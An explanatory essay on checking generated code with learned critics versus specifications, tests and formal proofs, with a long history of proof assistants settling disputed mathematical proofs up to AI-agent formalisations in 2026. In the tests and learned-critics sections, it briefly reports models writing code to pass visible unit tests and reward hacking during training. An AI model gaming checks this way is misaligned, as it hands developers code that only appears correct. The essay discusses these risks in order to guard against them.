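# When formal verification should replace learned critics in overseeing generated code

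## In what ways can a program be checked?

Checking a program means finding out whether it does what it ought to do. Programmers have long done this by reading one another's code and by using machines to run the code or analyze its text. Language models now write software faster than people can read it. To help with this, OpenAI trained a model to review code, and by October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

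Developers can check a program with a learned critic, which is a model trained or prompted to judge code, or with a mechanical check, such as a type system, a test or a proof. A mechanical check compares the program with something a person has written down precisely. A critic can work without that written standard, but the result of a mechanical check doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the code. Mathematicians have faced a similar choice between human referees and software that checks proofs.

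A function that sorts a list of integers is small enough to put through every kind of check. Given [3, 1, 2], a correct one returns [1, 2, 3].

### Specifications

A specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a program must do. It usually has two parts: a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true once it has finished. The two are written around the program as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds when the program C starts, Q holds when C ends. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) put the braces around the program instead, and gave rules for proving such statements from the program's text. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition. For Q to be true after the step x := x + 1, Q with x + 1 in place of x must be true before it. So {x ≥ 4} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 5}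 is a valid triple, and further rules chain such steps into proofs about whole programs. Hoare noted that the triple describes the result only if the program finishes. A program that loops forever therefore satisfies any postcondition, so a separate proof must show that the program stops.

The sort needs no precondition beyond having a list of integers to work on. Its postcondition takes more care. "The output is in order" looks right, but a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. *Week 7*, a set of course notes on the proof language Lean, uses this very case to show that the output must also have the same elements as the input. Even "the same elements" has a loose reading. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for another verification language, starts from a specification under which every member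 of the input is a member of the output and the reverse, and warns that a sort could then turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Counting closes the gap:

*For every list xs, f(xs) is in order, and every integer occurs in f(xs) exactly as many times as in xs.*

Only one list can satisfy both halves of the specification for a given input, so the specification fixes the function's output completely, but nothing else. Insertion sort, the method in most of these teaching texts, needs roughly 250 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers in random order. A better method needs about 20 million, and both meet the specification. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter in a textbook for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), discusses the time and memory that inserting an element takes but proves nothing about either.

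An older edition of that chapter, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, points out that you can prove a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. To address this, it defines "in order" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions, and asks the student to prove that the definitions are equivalent. A mistake is less likely to appear in two independent definitions than in one, though it still can.

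### Types and tests

A type describes what kind of value a variable may hold or a function may return, and a type system rejects programs that mix the kinds up. The sorting function has the type "list of integers to list of integers". If the language has a sound type system, a compiler that accepts the function has ruled out, without running it, that any input could make it return a word or a list containing a word. This guarantee is weak, because a function that always returns the empty list has the same type, and so does one that reverses its input. Most type systems cannot rule out certain errors at all, and Brown University's *Safety and Soundness* describes languages that settle as many safety checks as possible in advance and leave the undecidable ones until the program runs.

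A unit test, by contrast, runs the function on a single input and compares the result with an expected answer. Three tests for the sort might check that [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], that [5] gives [5], and that the empty list gives the empty list. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, in this case the person who wrote the expected answers. If all three tests pass, the function is right on those three inputs, but there are about 10^96 possible lists of ten 32-bit integers alone.

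The choice of inputs matters. None of those three lists contains a repeated number, so the function that deletes repeats passes. The one example test in Software Foundations sorts the first eleven digits of pi, which include repeated 1s, 3s and 5s, and would catch the error. But a function with the expected answers typed into it passes any fixed set of tests, which is a practical worry with generated code. When Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, had language models write programs to formal specifications, they hid the unit tests from the models because a model that saw them could easily write code to pass them.

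A property-based test replaces the fixed answers with a general rule and tries the rule on many generated inputs. According to Software Foundations, this takes a rule the computer can run, a generator of random inputs, a printer to display failures, and a "shrinker" that cuts a failing input down to a small one. The documentation for Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, opens with a sorting test. It checks that the output has the same set of elements as the input and that neighbours in the output are in order. But a Python set holds each value only once, so on lists of integers the function that deletes repeats passes this test too, and trying more random lists would not expose it.

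Random inputs find cases that a person would not think to try. The tutorial for the Hypothesis library has a sort that passes on integers but fails once the generator may produce fractional numbers. The reported counterexample is [1.0, nan, 0], where "nan" is the special value "not a number", which is neither smaller nor larger than anything. *Lecture 24*, course notes on the method, allows that either the function or the rule may be wrong when a test fails. The notes also say that the rule has to be quick to run. Testing "same elements" by listing every rearrangement of a ten-element list means up to 3,628,800 candidates, whereas counting each value takes a handful of steps.

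Fuzzing makes the heaviest use of random generation and needs the least specification. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes, hangs and memory errors. It might well find that a recursive insertion sort in Python fails on a list of a few thousand numbers, because Python limits how deeply a function may call itself. But it would miss a sorting function that always returns the empty list, because that function produces none of those failures.

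### Proofs

Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Two families of tools do this, and they differ mainly in whether the user or the tool finds the proof.

Automatic verifiers search for a proof themselves. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes preconditions after the word "requires" and postconditions after "ensures". The tool turns the code and conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which tries to prove them for all inputs at once. For loops, the programmer usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves, so it still holds when the loop ends. Verus works similarly on Rust programs and adds no run-time checks.

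Dafny's guide gives an example of a specification that is too weak. Its function for absolute value has a postcondition that requires only that the result be at least zero. The code is correct and the verifier accepts it, but the verifier rejects an added assertion that the absolute value of 3 is 3. When one piece of code calls another, Dafny uses only the postcondition of the called code, and a function that always returns 0 would satisfy this postcondition. The weakness therefore shows up as soon as other verified code depends on more than the postcondition guarantees, but it can go unnoticed if nothing calls the function.

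When a verifier rejects a program, either the code breaks its specification or the solver failed to find a proof that exists. According to the guide, it can be difficult to tell which.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a program writes the proof and the software checks it. Insertion sort, for example, sorts everything after the first element, then inserts the first element where it belongs. One lemma establishes that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered, and a second that insertion neither loses nor duplicates anything. The rest of the proof is by induction. The function is correct on the empty list, and if it is correct on lists of length n, the lemmas show that it is correct on lists of length n + 1. *Week 9*, from another set of Lean course notes, gives the whole proof in a few dozen lines, and it covers every list of natural numbers.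 The English commentary in the same notes wrongly suggests that returning the empty list would satisfy the "same elements" condition by itself, which is false for any non-empty input. Lean accepts the file anyway because it does not check the commentary.

Lean's verdict on a proof can be trusted because very little of Lean has to be correct. Its proof-finding tools produce a complete formal proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. Whatever produces the proof can be unreliable, even a language model that guesses. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish what it states, which includes the kernel, the compiler, the runtime, the model of the hardware and the specification.

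In a proof assistant, a type can also be a specification. *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* includes an exercise from Frade in which the sorting function's return type is "a list that is in order and is a permutation of the input". Passing the compiler's ordinary type check therefore proves that the function is correct, and a function that returns the empty list for every input would fail the check.

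Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any automatic checker can do. It states that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. "Sorts every list correctly" is such a property. Any automatic checker must therefore give a wrong answer, give up or run forever on some programs, and this includes learned critics, which are algorithms too. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the insertion sort proof, and nobody has to verify arbitrary code. Whoever commissions a program can insist that it come with a proof, and Bursuc and colleagues let their models rewrite a program to make its proof easier. The practical limit is then how much work it takes to find such programs and proofs.

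### Learned critics

The checks so far would not detect that the sort is slow, or that its name is misleading, unless someone had written down the requirement, but a learned critic might. It infers the code's intention from names, comments and surrounding code. Suppose a model writes a Python sort that first converts the list to a set. A critic could flag that this deletes repeated values and that the calling code seems to expect a list of the same length. If the function were named "unique_sorted", a good critic would not flag the deletion, since it is then presumably intended. A critic might also wrongly report that the function fails on an empty list.

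The simplest way to make a critic is to prompt a general language model with the task and the code and ask for a judgement. To train a dedicated scoring model, developers commonly collect pairs of programs for the same task, with the better one labelled, and adjust the model to score that one higher. Training usually minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and the worse program and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss shrinks as r₁ − r₂ grows.

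A learned critic may output a score, a verdict or written comments. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) combines these. One model explores the codebase and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3, and a second model marks each criterion as met or not without running the code. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A sorting program that met criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 but failed "keeps repeated values", with weight 3, would score 6/9, or about 0.67. The score is more informative than a bare failure, but a program that loses data still gets two thirds of the marks.

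A check's precision is the share of its reported faults that are real, and its recall is the share of real faults that it reports. A false alarm is a fault reported in correct code. If 20 of 100 functions are faulty and a critic flags 25, of which 15 are faulty, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and it has raised 10 false alarms. Unit tests with correct expected answers raise no false alarms but can have very low recall. A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it raises false alarms on correct programs whose proofs it cannot find. A critic can both miss faults and raise false alarms, and how often it does each has to be measured.

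Which errors are tolerable in a check depends on its purpose. One purpose is to train a code-writing model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts, a check gives each a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. The check may be a learned critic, which developers call a reward model in this role, or it may be mechanical. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training in which a checking function, such as a unit test, replaces the reward model. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) object in *Themis* that relying on running the code restricts training to functional correctness in self-contained programs, and they build reward models that score several criteria. Either kind of check invites reward hacking, in which the model learns to satisfy the check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

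The other use comes later, when a reviewer examines a finished change before it goes into the shared codebase. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the priorities are then reversed. A training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept one that is over-sensitive. It can also draw on extra information about the task. A reviewer has to work out what the developer wanted, often from an incomplete specification, and people stop reading a reviewer that cries wolf. They judge a comment's worth by this sum:

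*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a real fault would waste an hour, checking a reviewer's comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. The comment is then worth making if it is more than 21% likely to be right. A comment about a spelling mistake that would waste one minute is not worth making even if it is certainly right. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer separately from the reward for code generation. Trębacz and colleagues worry that if a single checker does both jobs, a model trained hard to score well with it may learn to write overcautious, stylised code that frustrates the people who have to work with it.

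## Why did mathematicians move some disputed proofs from referees to proof assistants?

A journal editor who receives a proof sends it to one or more specialists, called referees, who look for steps that don't follow. Referees rarely check every line, and they take most of the earlier results that the proof cites on trust. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and on journals they trust. This usually works, but it works badly for a proof that runs to hundreds of pages, and worse for one that rests on a computation, because a referee can read a program but can't follow the billions of steps it takes.

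*Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) starts the history of proof assistants in 1967, with Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath. Almost forty years passed before anyone used a proof assistant to check a famous disputed proof.

### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Human checkers had already missed a flaw in one proof of it. Alfred Kempe published that proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

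In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a new kind of proof that four colours are enough for any map. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of more than 1,400 small arrangements of regions and argued that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that if a map contains it, a four-colouring of some smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the whole. Every smaller map has a four-colouring, so the map that supposedly needs five colours would have one too, which is a contradiction. A computer spent over a thousand hours checking reducibility. Appel and Haken argued by hand that the map must contain an arrangement from the list, using diagrams that filled some 400 pages of microfiche.

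Other people confirmed the reducibility calculations with their own programs. Surprisingly, the hand-drawn half was harder to check. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, worked through about 40% of it for a thesis in 1981 and found an error, which Appel and Haken repaired in a 1989 book. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, gave up, and wrote their own on the same plan, using 633 arrangements. Their proof was a great improvement, but readers still had to trust that ordinary computer programs did what the paper said they did.

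Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research made it unnecessary for readers to trust the programs. Around 2000, Gonthier and Benjamin Werner began rewriting the reducibility program in the language of Rocq and proving that any arrangement the program reports as reducible really is. Rocq could then run the program on all 633 arrangements as part of checking the proof. By 2005 Gonthier had a formal proof of the whole four-color theorem, in about 60,000 lines, including the verified program. This was the first famous transfer of a disputed proof from referees to a proof assistant. Anyone who still doubted the theorem had to doubt either Rocq or the formal statement about maps.

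### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and a graduate student, Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. Hales reduced the problem to a few thousand local arrangements of spheres and used a computer to bound the density of each. The submission had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

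The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth. After four years, Fejes Tóth reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The panel had found no fatal error, and the 99% was their impression of the part they could not check. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy" and would never be able to certify the proof. The *Annals* published it anyway in 2005.

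By then, Hales had already started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof, which he guessed would take twenty years. The first step was to rewrite the argument as a detailed blueprint for human readers. This revealed errors in the original, which Hales and colleagues corrected in 2010. Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer wrote a program in Isabelle that lists the possible arrangements, and proved the list complete. Others worked in HOL Light, another proof assistant, where checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. The team finished in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the whole effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

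Of all the cases here, this is the clearest one of a proof assistant settling something that referees had tried and failed to settle.

### The odd order theorem

Another big formalisation, finished two years before Flyspeck, checked a proof that no one seriously disputed. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that one can build it up from commutative pieces. (A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube.) Their paper filled a whole issue of its journal, at 255 pages. By the time of the formalisation, specialists had simplified the proof and written two books on the simplified version.

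Gonthier led a team of about fifteen at a joint laboratory of Microsoft Research and Inria, the French computing institute. They spent six years on a formal proof in Rocq and completed it in September 2012. They chose the theorem because it was hard. The four colour proof is mostly one enormous case check, whereas this one draws on several branches of algebra, and the team wanted to know whether a proof assistant could handle that range. Most of the roughly 150,000 lines are a reusable library of general algebra. The result added little evidence for the theorem, since almost everyone already believed it.

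### Voevodsky's errors

Vladimir Voevodsky had a more personal reason. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2002 for work in algebraic geometry that rested partly on a paper from the early 1990s. While lecturing on that paper in 1999 and 2000, he found a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. No one could save the lemma as stated, but a weaker and more complicated one turned out to be enough. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work, and none had noticed the mistake.

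The second error was worse, because the theorem itself was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published it in 1991. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that it was false, but he couldn't point to the wrong step. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky still believed the theorem until 2013.

In a 2014 essay, Voevodsky concluded from this that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct. Such trust spares mathematicians from checking everything, but it had also let both mistakes go uncorrected. Voevodsky wanted to do even more intricate work and saw proof assistants as the only way to be sure it was correct, so he spent roughly the last decade of his career on them and on new foundations for mathematics designed to suit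 them.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for a formal check before anyone had found anything wrong. Scholze and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding part of analysis, the mathematics of limits and continuity, so that algebraic methods would apply to it. The whole construction depended on one theorem about what they call liquid vector spaces. Scholze had spent much of 2019 struggling with its proof. Study groups around the world then read the lecture notes, but as far as Scholze knew, none of them reached the proof.

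In December 2020 Scholze posted a public challenge on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an advocate of Lean. Scholze admitted that he had lingering doubts and that he had sometimes persuaded people with wrong arguments. Authors rarely say this. It was the situation Voevodsky had worried about, in which a famous author writes an unpleasant proof and readers have every reason to accept it without checking it carefully.

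Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who took up the challenge in Lean. They checked the central technical part of the proof by the end of May 2021 and the full theorem in July 2022. The proof was right, apart from small imprecisions. Scholze also understood it better afterwards, because the formalisers had to isolate what each step used, and Commelin found a simpler replacement for one of the more complex ingredients. Nineteen months from challenge to finished proof was quick for current research at this level, compared with eleven years for Flyspeck.

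### Fermat's Last Theorem and the simple groups

People wrote nearly all of the formal proofs described so far. In 2026 language models took over most of the writing. Hales calls it autoformalisation when an AI system reads a paper and outputs the formal proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to get around it. Refereeing worked here, since it caught a serious error before publication, and experts have trusted the corrected 1995 proof ever since.

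Buzzard had a grant of £1 million over five years to formalise a modern version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic set a team of agents running its language model, Claude, to work on the same theorem, and they finished in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the humans wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents broke the theorem into a graph of smaller statements, checked whether one another's statements were true, and proved them in parallel. Earlier attempts without a shared graph had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The finished proof is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the community library it builds on.

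Buzzard compiled the code on a borrowed 96-core machine and confirmed that it checks. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, concludes that the work tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" about the theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of it, and most number theorists were 100% sure. The work is interesting for what else one could now check, such as papers that assume results "known to the experts". Buzzard would like a machine to establish exactly what those papers assume. Fermat's Last Theorem was also the last entry to be formalized on Freek Wiedijk's list, *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, which had been a benchmark for proof assistants for twenty years.

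There was more reason to doubt the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the pieces from which every finite group is built, and the theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein declared it complete in 1983, although one large case rested on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, in about 1,200 pages. Referees had read the articles one at a time, and perhaps nobody had checked the whole proof.

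On 26 October 2026 the start-up Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the mistakes they found in the literature were misprints, errors in tables or forgotten hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main results on which the classification depends. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it another way. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the theorem is true but the published proof was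 wrong.

This project gives the best evidence of any described here that referees miss flaws in very long proofs. It also suggests that those flaws were not fatal, since each could be repaired. None of the formalisations described here has overturned the theorem it set out to check. The one false theorem in this history is Voevodsky and Kapranov's, which a human mathematician refuted with a counterexample.

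Proofs can now also be formally checked before anyone disputes them. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, unveiled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis built with Claude in November 2026, the teams behind Lean certified it the next day, as Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard warns in the same post that a reader must still check that the formal statement matches the paper's.

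### How the effort has changed

| Result | Formal proof finished | Time taken | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 2005 | about 5 years | Gonthier, with Werner |
| Odd order theorem | 2012 | 6 years | team of about 15 |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 11 years | Hales and 21 co-authors |
| Liquid vector spaces | 2022 | 19 months | volunteers led by Commelin |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 11 days | AI agents, with occasional human comments |
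| Poincaré conjecture | 2026 | just over 2 weeks, after about 4 months of preparation | 3 engineers, mathematicians and AI agents |
| Finite simple groups | 2026 | 24 days | AI agents directed by Axiom's staff |

The odd order theorem, six years' work for Gonthier's team, is a single step in the classification that Axiom formalised in 24 days.

Line counts exaggerate the change. Flyspeck produced 500,000 lines over 20 work-years, or 25,000 per work-year, while the Fermat run averaged well over a million lines a day. But machine-written proofs are wordy. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. autoformalised the proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. The AI projects also built on a great deal of earlier work. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors, and Anthropic's agents adapted 106 files from earlier work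 on Fermat. The agents' own argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and an earlier formal proof by other people covers the smaller ones.

*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of costs. The group, centred on Peking University, reports spending about $20,000 on AI subscriptions and $5,000 on servers for a proof of about 2.8 million lines. That is less than a cent a line, excluding the salaries of three engineers and several mathematicians.

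In their account, AI agents wrote the proofs, but mathematicians still had to decide which statements were worth proving and whether the route through them made sense. From May to August the group had AI systems formalise textbook chapters, which produced some 500,000 lines, but progress was slow. In September the group started again from about 90 milestone statements, spread along the proof, which mathematicians reviewed while the agents worked on them. Review of one milestone, about deforming loops, revealed that it lacked the assumption that a surface joining the loops exists.

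### Perelman and Mochizuki

Mathematicians settled the Poincaré conjecture without a proof assistant. It states that every closed three-dimensional space in which any loop can shrink to a point is topologically a sphere. Grigori Perelman posted three highly condensed preprints containing the key arguments in 2002 and 2003. He never sent them to a journal, but he gave lectures and answered questions in the United States in 2003. Over the next three years, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu each wrote out the argument at length. They found gaps and slips that they could fix with Perelman's own methods. By 2006 specialists agreed that the proof was right. The formal proof was completed twenty years later and followed Morgan and Tian's book.

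Perelman's proof was hard, but it contained no vast computation, and experts could expand its terse steps into arguments that other experts accepted. People could referee it, given a few years and enough interest.

The abc conjecture is a contrasting case. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide at least one of them. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > d^(1+ε). This triple is one of them when ε = 0.4, since 30^1.4 is about 117, which is less than 128.

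In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four papers, totalling about 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using his new "inter-universal Teichmüller theory", or IUT. Few people could follow them. Within months, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that this was Mochizuki's problem, because an argument only counts as a proof once its author can convince other mathematicians. In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto and concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper, has a gap that no small change would fix. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2021 a Kyoto journal whose chief editor is Mochizuki published the papers after refereeing, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

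Both sides of this argument might seem to want a proof assistant, and two groups are now trying to check the proof with one. One is Project LANA, which ZEN University in Japan runs with researchers from Utrecht and Alberta and which began preparing in 2023 (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA*, 2026). ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that the project was still suspending judgement in July 2026. Many of its members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the same place where Scholze and Stix had stopped. They don't know whether the gap is in the mathematics or in their own understanding, and they have yet to state the disputed points in a form they could translate into Lean.

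Mochizuki's own group has been working on formalisation since autumn 2025. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and offers "skeletal" code for the last step to Corollary 3.12. This code can record how Mochizuki thinks the parts of the argument fit together, but it can't settle the dispute until someone fills in the proofs.

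Alpöge announced on 7 December 2026 that work with a colleague and Claude had proved a long list of results, including the abc conjecture. So far only the Lean statements are public, and each has the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where its proof should be. If the proofs are published and Lean accepts them, the conjecture will be a theorem, but that won't show that Mochizuki's argument for it works.

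### What the successful transfers shared

In every successful case, people agreed beforehand on what to prove. Hales and the referees were unsure about the same proof, so a formal proof of the conjecture could satisfy all of them. It also helps when the statement is short. Miranda (2026) observes in *Asking the Right Question* that a person can check the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and leave the hundreds of pages of argument to Lean's kernel. The classification of simple groups has a statement that is harder to check, because it depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

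Referees also could not reasonably check these arguments, for reasons that varied by proof. The four colour and Kepler proofs contained huge computations, and the classification was too long for one reader. The proof about liquid vector spaces was much shorter than the others, but so unpleasant to read that its author suspected nobody had read it.

Somebody also paid for the work, usually for reasons other than doubt about the proof. Hales and Scholze wanted to be sure of their own theorems, but Microsoft and Inria wanted to find out how much algebra a proof assistant could handle, and Anthropic wanted to see what Claude could do. Funding was the tightest constraint for a long time, because very few theorems could attract 20 work-years of skilled labour. A university department could consider a project that cost $25,000 plus salaries.

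Mochizuki's claim has all of these advantages and is still unresolved. The abc conjecture takes one sentence to state, ordinary refereeing cannot settle whether the papers are correct, and two institutions are paying for the work. But the claim lacks a version of the argument that people outside Mochizuki's circle can spell out step by step. Nearly all the successful projects had one before the formal work began. Gonthier used the proof by Robertson and colleagues, and later the two books on the odd order theorem. Hales wrote a blueprint, Zhang and colleagues had Morgan and Tian's account, and Anthropic's agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. A proof assistant is very good at showing that a step is missing, and an AI system can now often supply one, as Axiom's agents did for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. But if nobody can say what the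 author's step was, a machine that fills the gap in its own way proves the theorem without settling whether the original argument works.

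## Do the lessons of mathematics carry over to programs?

The proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were too much for referees to check in full, and proof assistants settled both. Generated code is now too much for human reviewers, so it seems to follow that proof assistants should settle that as well. This is an argument by analogy, and it relies on four things that were true of the theorems:

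1. People agree on what needs proving.
2. The statement is much shorter than the proof, so a person can check it.
3. The statement stays the same after somebody has proved it.
4. What the proof is about is also what people go on to use.

Mathematicians can nearly take these for granted. With programs, each of them holds in some cases and fails in others.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

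Hardly anyone would dispute that a compression program must, above all, give back the original file when it decompresses a compressed one. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, reports that Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean and then proved that decompression recovers the original data at every compression level, for any data under about a gigabyte.

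Agreement is harder to reach when a request passes through many people. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines that the people want peace, which the President takes to mean a strong defence. The Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician is writing a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. A proof could show that the program distinguishes the voltages correctly, but everyone above the technician could still disagree about whether it is the right program. De Moura accepts that a specification for a voting system or a medical device "encodes values, not just logic".

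The zlib theorem is also short, at three lines of Lean, partly because it leaves so much out. A compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The main evidence that the Lean version compresses data, and in the right format, is that it passed the original library's test suite.

Some programs have no short specification. The best-known example, from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), is the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. Somebody had to decide on each rate, so a specification that left any of them out would be incomplete. De Millo and colleagues add that the specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves.

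A specification as long as the code can still be much shorter than the proof. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a verified operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009 and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). A specification as long as the C would have been one twenty-third the length of the proof, but it wouldn't have helped a reviewer much, since they could have read the C instead. For programs, then, it is more useful to compare the specification with the code, taking into account how hard each is to read. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. Insertion sort, for example, could be the specification for a faster sorting method.

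Whether a specification stays fixed depends on the kind of program. De Millo and colleagues grant that specifications for algorithms can last for centuries, but say that those for production systems change "daily or hourly". Richard Hill, who worked for a market research company, gave figures from a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, the letters that the same journal printed in November 1979. Maintenance and enhancement took 48% of staff hours. Enhancements for users made up 40% of that, or about 19% of all hours, while emergency fixes and routine debugging made up 17%, or about 8% of all hours. The survey is very old, but it shows why a finished proof is worth less for a payroll program than for a theorem, since the proof covers only the old version of the program once the pay rates change.

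Miranda points out that Lean is an ordinary programming language as well as a proof assistant, so people can run the same code that a proof is about. In the zlib experiment, however, Claude's theorem is about a Lean replacement for the C library that many systems still depend on, and only the shared test suite connects the two. Even if everyone switched to the Lean version, they would run it on physical machines, which a proof describes only through a model.

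### Does anyone have to read the proof?

Computer scientists argued about this long before language models could write code. In *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education* (1978), John McCarthy called it "a continuing disgrace" that people still debugged programs. He wanted them instead to prove that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking the proof and writing as much of it as possible.

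De Millo and colleagues thought this hope rested on a mistake about mathematics. They argued that a proof does little by itself to convince people of a theorem, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, refereeing it, restating it in their own terms, generalising it and using it elsewhere. They described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in either. The Japanese group gave way, for the time being, only when a third group's proof agreed with the American one.

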